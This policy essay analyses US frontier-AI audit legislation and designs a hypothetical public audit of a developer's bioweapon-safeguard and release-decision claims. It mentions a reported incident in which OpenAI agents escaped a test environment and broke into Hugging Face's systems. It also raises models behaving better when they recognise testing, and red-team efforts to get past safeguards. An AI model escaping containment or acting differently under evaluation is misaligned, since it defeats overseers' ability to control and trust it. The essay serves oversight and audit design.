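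Voluntary testing can find real faults. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the center's staff had found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT agent that an attacker could have used to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. Companies that want to know about their faults have good reason to cooperate, but the center cannot compel a company to be tested, even though the public most needs a check when the company does not want one.

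In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the center harder to close, but it would still need a legal right of access to test a model against the developer's wishes.

### The FRONTIER Act

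The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a second Obernolte bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create such a right but give it to private firms. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers before it.

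| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor every year |
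| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Retain an independent verification organization (IVO) |

A company must pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion of its investors' money but had only $40 million in sales would need no audit, however dangerous its models were. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which is a mistake because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. A company whose best models stayed below 10²⁶ operations would fall outside the bill entirely.

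The annual audit closely follows Illinois's, although the bill adds access to personnel and systems. The bill also adds the IVO, a private body licensed by an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, whereas the annual auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework.

The bill's criteria for answering that are hard to apply. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a developer expects a model to produce benefits worth $50 billion, and the model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so its safeguards would be adequate. An IVO could dispute the 1 percent, but it would also have to judge the developer's forecast of the benefits, and nobody has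 a reliable way to test such a forecast.

### Who would control the verifiers

The developer would choose its own IVO, much as Boeing chose the employees who made findings for the FAA. But the Commerce Department would have more control over the verifier than Illinois does. An applicant for a license would have to submit its methods and its staff's qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The department would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

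Fathom, which advocates this kind of verification, favors competing verifiers that improve their methods and lose their licenses if their work proves unreliable. The threat of revocation gives an IVO a reason to report problems, but it works slowly. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could keep its license for years undetected, while a client could replace a strict one within months. The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to regulations. It forbids developers to tie the annual auditor's pay to the audit's result, but the section on IVOs has no such ban.

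The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they had assessed. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity, few firms might take on the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But it would also remove one of the main pressures on verifiers to be thorough, so the licensing office would have to do even more to make sure they are.

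### What an IVO could see and do

The developer would have to give an IVO prompt access, on request, to unredacted records, staff, systems and other necessary information. It could impose only confidentiality and security rules "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets. If it still withheld something important, the IVO would have to disclose this scope limitation in its report. The review would also cover models that the developer used only internally.

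An IVO would report at least every six months, with the following deadlines:

1. It sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate.
4. The developer sends Commerce a summary, including the IVO's opinion, within 30 days of receiving the report.

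Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time would make it harder for the developer to negotiate a finding away first, though the bill does not stop an IVO from sharing an earlier draft. An IVO that decides new information undermines its conclusions would have to file a supplemental report within seven days of that decision.

Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a result or to check a model after a major change. Checking after a major change would help with the problem the FAA had when Boeing made its flight software more powerful late in development. But the bill does not require a different IVO to reproduce a result, so Commerce might ask an IVO to confirm its own findings.

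*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that the bill lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. It is right about the records. The bill makes developers and IVOs keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it does not directly require developers to log every test as they run it. An IVO with full access to the files could still miss an unfavorable test that nobody recorded. Commerce could partly fix this when it writes the minimum requirements for frameworks.

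### When a developer refuses

A very large developer that denied access could be fined up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is far more than Illinois's penalty but only about 0.7 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The Justice Department, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could also seek a court order requiring the developer to comply, which would probably worry the company more than the fine.

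The bill is less clear about a developer that gives the IVO everything and then ignores its advice. The developer must describe its response, but the list of punishable violations does not include rejecting a recommended fix. Regulations could make some fixes mandatory. Otherwise, Commerce would have to rely on its emergency powers, which apply only to an imminent catastrophic risk.

In such an emergency, the IVO would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and would end sooner if the developer asked for a hearing and got an early decision. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to prison.

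The public would learn less than the government. Developers would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each IVO report, and Commerce could review any redaction that it or an attorney general thought too broad. The reports and supporting material that Commerce received would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist could not use it to get the full version. Some secrecy is sensible, but outsiders would have to trust Commerce to notice when a redaction hid a poor test.

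### What GAO would do under the bill

Section 7, the only section that mentions GAO, would require it to report every year on how many IVOs are licensed, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they are from the AI industry. GAO is well suited to this because IVOs would have to report their funding to Commerce, and GAO has long experience with such records.

The bill doesn't authorize GAO to examine a developer, question its staff or repeat an IVO's tests. GAO could still try to get the IVOs' reports from Commerce under its general right to agency records. The bill's exemption from freedom of information law restricts requests from the public and does not mention GAO. But Commerce would receive the evidence behind those reports only if it asked, and GAO can't inspect records that Commerce never obtained. GAO's leaders also named Commerce in 2026 as one of the particularly uncooperative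 departments.

The Commerce Department's inspector general might be able to check more. A subpoena for a developer's test logs is hard to justify when no agency program depends on them, but under the FRONTIER Act, the logs could show whether the department was licensing competent verifiers.

The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. It does not define "new", so it is debatable whether existing state laws could still be enforced. If they could not, federal audits with better access would replace Illinois's. But if Commerce was slow to license IVOs or lenient with them, no state could require a stricter check.

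### Anthropic's draft and the bills' prospects

Anthropic has circulated a different bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

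Both of the draft's main differences from the FRONTIER Act have advantages. Under the Act, Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after the first license was issued to retain an IVO. The first assessments might therefore come more than 18 months after the bill became law, while unlicensed evaluators could start sooner. Going to court first would also protect a company from a secretary of commerce who wanted to punish it for political reasons. Under the Act, courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it.

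But without licenses, the government could not remove a bad evaluator from the market. Officials who have to persuade a judge also need strong evidence before they act, so Anthropic's approach would depend even more on someone having a strong right to inspect the developer.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Anthropic's was still a draft when it leaked. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models in response to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none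 had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Illinois's audits, due to begin a year later, could then be the first that any American law requires of a frontier developer.

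## Designing a public audit of a frontier AI safety claim

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in early December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An invented case can show what a thorough audit by a public body would involve.

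Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards fail on fewer than 0.1 percent of requests for help with biological weapons, and that it followed its own frontier AI framework in every release decision last year. Congress asks a public auditor to check both claims and gives the auditor the legal powers it needs.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The auditor first has to define "request" and "failure" in the 0.1 percent claim. A request could be one message or a whole conversation. A failure could be an answer that breaks the developer's policy or one that would really help someone make a weapon. The auditor chooses to count whole conversations and to define failure as real help with making a weapon. These choices are closer to how GAO judged the chatbots in 2026 than to how OpenAI counted its bad responses.

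The auditor also has to decide which requests belong in the category. Suppose users send the model 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them seek help with a biological weapon. The developer's filter recognizes and blocks 90 of these, so the developer reports no failures. If the model answers the other 10, the true failure rate is 10 percent. The developer doesn't count those 10 because it uses the same filter to block requests and to count them.

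To find dangerous requests that the filter missed, the auditor could run a second filter that flags far too much, and have people read what it flags. Reading traffic at random would turn up too few, since only one request in a million is a dangerous one that the filter missed. For the test itself, the auditor builds a large pool of requests. Some are real ones with personal details removed, and biologists write the rest in the style of real users.

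The auditor writes down the definitions, the number of tests and the pass mark before testing starts, and deposits the plan with a third party. Scientists call this pre-registration, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for AI audits.

### How many tests are enough

If the safeguards fail on a share *p* of requests, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants a system that fails 0.1 percent of the time to have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing:

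0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires *n* ≥ 2,995

According to the statistical rule of three, if *n* tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. About 3,000 tests without a failure would therefore support the developer's claim.

But a single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the upper bound to about 0.16 percent, and the developer would not pass even if its claim were true. A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer, as this table shows.

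| True failure rate | Chance of passing 3,000 tests with no failures allowed | Chance of passing 10,000 tests with up to four failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 3 percent |
| 0.05 percent | 22 percent | 44 percent |
| 0.02 percent | 55 percent | 95 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 74 percent | Over 99 percent |

The auditor chooses the larger test. Four or fewer failures would support the claim. Sixteen or more would be good evidence against it, because a system with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1 percent would fail that often in less than 5 percent of such tests. With 5 to 15 failures, the auditor should report that the developer's claim is "not shown", as GAO did with the Patriot.

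The auditor must not add tests after a disappointing result unless the plan allowed for it. Suppose it planned 3,000 tests, found one failure, and then ran 1,750 more without another. The total would look sufficient, because one failure in 4,750 tests gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate. But if the auditor always allowed this extension, a system with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent would pass about 8 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

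Two other problems could make the result look stronger than it is. The formula assumes the tests are independent, and 3,000 rewordings of 30 requests are not. If all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, the auditor has effectively run only 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10 percent. Graders also make mistakes. If they recognize only 80 percent of harmful answers, the auditor needs 3,750 clean tests to support the claim instead of 3,000.

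Most of the 10,000 answers will be plain refusals, which software can filter out and people can spot-check. Suppose 500 need a closer look, and two biologists each spend 15 minutes on every one. Each biologist would need 125 hours, or a little over three weeks of full-time work.

### Testing against someone who keeps trying

The bound covers only requests like those in the pool. It provides little information about the risk from a determined adversary, who can try many times and look for the unusual request that works.

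The auditor therefore runs a second test and reports the result as a length of time. Three specialists in breaking AI safeguards have 15 working days to get a usable answer. They know how the filters work, log every attempt, and stop when the time runs out, much as GAO's investigators did in their 2026 chatbot test.

Developers often lift the usual limits on testers' accounts, which helps testers try many attacks quickly. But Brundage and colleagues point out that testers with special treatment can't properly test the defenses that watch for suspicious accounts. Some of the team should therefore use ordinary accounts, without the staff who monitor accounts knowing. This would break the developer's terms of service, so these testers need legal protection, often called a safe harbor.

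The team also needs a version of the model without its filters, so that biologists can assess how much it helps. A single safeguard failure could be serious if that help is detailed and accurate, but matters less if even this version gives little useful help.

Finally, the auditor has to know that it is testing the model that customers use. The developer runs the computers that return the answers, so it could in principle substitute different answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied a simple version of this substitution. They trained 1,500 small models and tried to detect when a developer had reported a model's response to a different input. Detection depended mainly on access to the models' internal layers. These models were far simpler than a chatbot, so the result may not apply to chatbots. An easier but weaker check is to also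 send some of the test requests through ordinary accounts and compare the failure rates.

### Checking 200 release decisions

For the second claim, the developer gives the auditor a list of 200 release decisions. Under the developer's framework, each decision should have a finished safety test, a named person who approved the release, and a date.

The auditor first checks whether the list is complete by comparing it with the automatic log of changes to the live product. If the log shows 212 changes and the list has only 200, 12 went out with no recorded decision. The comparison should include changes that look minor, such as a relaxed filter threshold.

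Reading 200 files closely would take a long time, so the auditor could draw 50 at random. If 10 of the 200 decisions broke the rules, the chance that the sample misses all of them is:

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (141/151) ≈ 0.05

As with the FAA's certification plans, a random sample is much worse at catching a single bad decision. This sample would miss it 75 percent of the time. The auditor can reduce this risk by reading every file on a new model or a weakened safeguard. If there are 20 of those, it then samples 50 of the other 180.

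For each file, the auditor compares the time stamp on the test results with the time of the approval, and repeats any calculation the approval relied on. The auditor then interviews the person who signed the approval, without a manager present. A public auditor would need its own legal right to do this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, does not require access to the people who built the system or to the development process.

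The developer may still refuse to hand something over. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-point scale that deals with this well. The lowest rating is for inadequate access, and the next lowest is for a company that gave access but fell short of basic industry practice. If the auditor cannot rate one stage for lack of access, the whole system gets the lowest rating, so a company scores better by showing bad records than by withholding them.

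### Powers, staff, security and publication

The table lists what each step requires.

| Step | Powers | Staff | Security rules | What the auditor publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the claim | Access to the developer's definitions, policies and past results | Lead auditor, statistician | A third party holds the plan until testing ends | The definitions, the pass mark and the date of the plan |
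| Routine tests | High-volume access to the model; samples of real requests | Statistician, engineer, two biologists | The developer may not keep the test requests or train on them | The model version, number of tests, number of failures and upper bound |
| Attack tests | A version without filters; ordinary accounts; a safe harbor | Three specialists in breaking safeguards | Isolated computers; only the developer and cleared officials learn of a working attack | The time allowed, the time to the first success and what the attackers knew |
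| Records | Logs, decision files and private interviews | Two records auditors | The auditors read files on the developer's premises | How many decisions they checked, how many broke the rules and what the developer withheld |
| Report | The right to publish without the developer's consent | Lead auditor | The developer may propose redactions; an outside arbiter settles disputes | The findings, the developer's reply and the conditions that would end their validity |

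The audit needs ten people for about four months. At GAO's average staff cost, that comes to roughly $740,000. Computing time and the higher pay of AI specialists could bring the total to about $1 million.

Suppose the routine tests produce three harmful answers, and the specialists get past the safeguards after 31 hours. The auditor should publish both results together, because a summary of only the routine tests would be accurate but badly misleading. The routine tests support the developer's claim, with an upper bound of about 0.08 percent on the rate of harmful answers to requests like those in the pool. The specialists' result shows that a skilled attacker could succeed in less than a week of work.

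The auditors should also state in the report when its conclusions lapse. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. In this audit, the conclusions would lapse after any change that should trigger a new review, such as a weaker filter.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

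| Level | Time | Typical access | Cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between what the documents say and what staff do; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; logs, safety documents and staff from several teams | About $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
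| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant internal messages | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to cheat |

An audit's assurance level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that the company's safeguards are very poor. Companies may be tempted to advertise the level as a safety grade, so a public auditor should explain the difference every time it reports one.

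The example audit comes closest to AAL-2. It lasts months, draws on direct evidence, compares documents with practice and checks that the tested model is the one in use. But it covers only one hazard and one year of release decisions, whereas an AAL-2 audit also examines the company's broader practices. The example audit would probably not catch a developer that had falsified the log of live changes. To rule that out, the auditor would need continuous monitoring, which becomes substantial only at AAL-3.

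Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, with AAL-3 possible in early 2027 at the earliest.

Developers have not always granted even AAL-1 access since then. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could examine only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Investigating one incident is a narrower job than an audit, but the researchers had less time than a typical AAL-1 audit takes, even though the incident was serious enough to prompt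 calls for new laws.

### GAO, an inspector general or a testing institute

Congress could give the work to an existing public body such as GAO. GAO's main advantage is that it works for Congress, so the president cannot dismiss its head. Its staff are also used to comparing claims with records. GAO's independence from the president became more valuable in June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that the ruling ended a ninety-year arrangement under which Congress could protect the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president. The president could probably dismiss members of a new AI safety commission in the executive branch for publishing an unwelcome finding.

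The fight over GAO's next head shows that being in the legislative branch does not fully protect the agency. GAO would also have to hire people who can attack a model's safeguards, at a time when it is losing staff. It could not order the developer to fix anything, because the Comptroller General may not exercise executive power. That limit matters less than it seems because an auditor's job is to find out whether the claim is true, and another agency can act on the answer.

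An inspector general (IG) for AI would be better at following up on tips. If the developer in the example had run a second set of tests and hidden the bad results, an employee would be the most likely person to report it. The IG could then subpoena the documents. Congress could place the IG's office in the Commerce Department and extend its jurisdiction to frontier developers.

But the president can dismiss IGs, as happened in 2025. Auditing private laboratories would also be far from an IG's usual work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a US government project to build human-level AI, which would fall within an IG's normal remit, and still recommends specialized internal audit beyond standard government oversight. An IG overseeing private laboratories would need at least as much extra expertise.

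A government testing institute could start the technical half of the audit soonest. It already employs people who attack models, and it can ask intelligence agencies what real weapon-makers are trying to learn. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the start of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. They estimated that two of the best-known nonprofit evaluators were much smaller, with roughly 21 to 50 employees at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research.

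The institutes work closely with developers, finding faults before release and helping companies fix them. This is useful, but in a later audit they might have to judge safeguards they had helped to improve. Separate teams could reduce this conflict. The institutes also have little experience with the records half of the audit. Their staff answer to ministers or the president, so a government that wanted its national AI companies to look safe could delay a bad result or keep it secret.

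### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, with government setting the minimum standards and penalizing bad work. They doubt that governments have the expertise and speed needed, and they argue that spreading the work among private bodies would keep any one institution from gaining too much power over AI. They also note that hybrid bodies, such as the one that oversees US financial auditors, can pay more than government salaries, which they consider critical when overseeing a lucrative industry. Private audit firms can also pay more.

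The case for private firms on pay is good but not decisive, because the British government has shown that a state can pay technical staff well above its normal scale. The case on scale looks weaker. By the paper's own figures, one government institute was larger than METR and Apollo combined, and the whole field of specialized evaluators has only a few hundred full-time staff. Private firms may still grow faster from here, because they can hire university researchers part-time or form a consortium with a large accounting firm whose staff already know how to check records.

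The more serious objection is that the audited company usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cited Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, and wanted the field to make progress toward other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Under the December pledges, however, the companies hire the auditors themselves.

The small number of frontier developers makes it harder for an auditor to stay independent. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the December pledge would get about 17 percent of its revenue from each, on average, so losing any one of them would hurt it financially. Insurers could pay for the audits instead, or a levy on all developers could cover the cost.

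Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a different arrangement, an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could pay well and would not have to compete for clients. But if the developers controlled its board, they could all benefit from easy tests.

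A public supervisor would have to repeat some of the private auditors' work. Suppose six developers each have two audits a year, and two of the 12 audits are careless. Repeating three at random would cost about $3 million and give the supervisor a 45 percent chance of picking at least one careless audit. That might be enough to worry an audit firm that depends on its license. But the supervisor would need its own testers, so the government would still need some scarce specialists, though fewer than if it did every audit itself.

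| Host | What it could start first | What Congress would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged GAO | Covert attack tests through ordinary accounts | A right to enter developers' premises, read their records and question their staff; money for testers |
| Inspector general for AI | The review of release decisions | Jurisdiction over developers; power to summon witnesses |
| Government testing institute | Routine and attack tests | Compulsory access; a right to publish without a minister's or president's approval |
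| Supervised private auditors | Routine tests under voluntary contracts | A public body that assigns and pays the auditors and repeats some of their work |

The fourth arrangement could bring the most skills to the example audit, but only if the public body chooses the auditors. If the developer chooses them, GAO or a testing institute would be more credible, even with a smaller team.

### What a developer could object to

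A developer may reasonably worry that auditors would expose its trade secrets, because even someone who can only send requests to a model can sometimes extract training data or use the answers to train a rival model. But the audit in the example does not require anyone to copy the model or read its training data. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors can sometimes substitute one resource for another. More queries and computing power mattered more than access to a model's internals for measuring whether it treated two groups differently, but internal access was hard to replace for detecting manipulated answers. An auditor can therefore ask for the most sensitive access only where a specific test needs it.

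Companies already share secrets in mergers through "clean teams", people who may see the other company's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. The auditor could work in a similar way on the developer's premises. Instead of taking copies of its evidence, it could keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file, so that it could later prove a change. The developer would have to store the originals.

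A leak of the audit's results could do more harm than the loss of a trade secret, because by the end the auditor holds dangerous answers and perhaps a working way around the safeguards. The auditor can limit the damage by showing the biologists the answers but not the prompts that produced them, and showing the records auditors neither. Researchers have also tried running tests inside sealed hardware, so that the developer cannot see the questions and the auditor cannot see the model. Brundage and colleagues say that a pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute used only small systems not in commercial use. Some risk of a leak would remain, which is a good reason to keep the team small and reserve audits this deep for claims about serious hazards.

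Speed is a harder problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that a major new model appeared about every 110 days. At that rate, a four-month audit would finish after the next release. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* similarly describes systems as changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

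Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model go out of date quickly, while findings about a company's governance last much longer. The auditor could therefore review release decisions once a year and repeat only the tests for each important new model. If each answer takes 30 seconds and the computers handle 50 at a time, 10,000 tests take under two hours. Six biologists could share the close reading in about a week while the attack team does its three weeks of work. If the pool of requests is ready in advance, the audit would delay a release by about a month. That is still a drawback, especially when the new model has better safeguards than the old one. Developers should release urgent security fixes first and have them audited afterwards.

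The objection that audits give false reassurance is the hardest to answer. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many questions about the state of the science and the independence of the evaluators. Financial auditors have long had a related problem, because much of the public believes a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less. A model that recognizes when it is being tested could also behave better for the auditor than for a customer.

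Even a true claim can reassure people too much. With 100 dangerous requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1 percent means about 37 harmful answers a year. An auditor that publishes this number beside the percentage gives readers a better idea of the risk, though some will remember only that the company passed. Refusing to audit would not protect them, because they would still hear the developer's own figure of under 0.1 percent. The auditor can at least decline to issue a seal or certificate that the developer could advertise.
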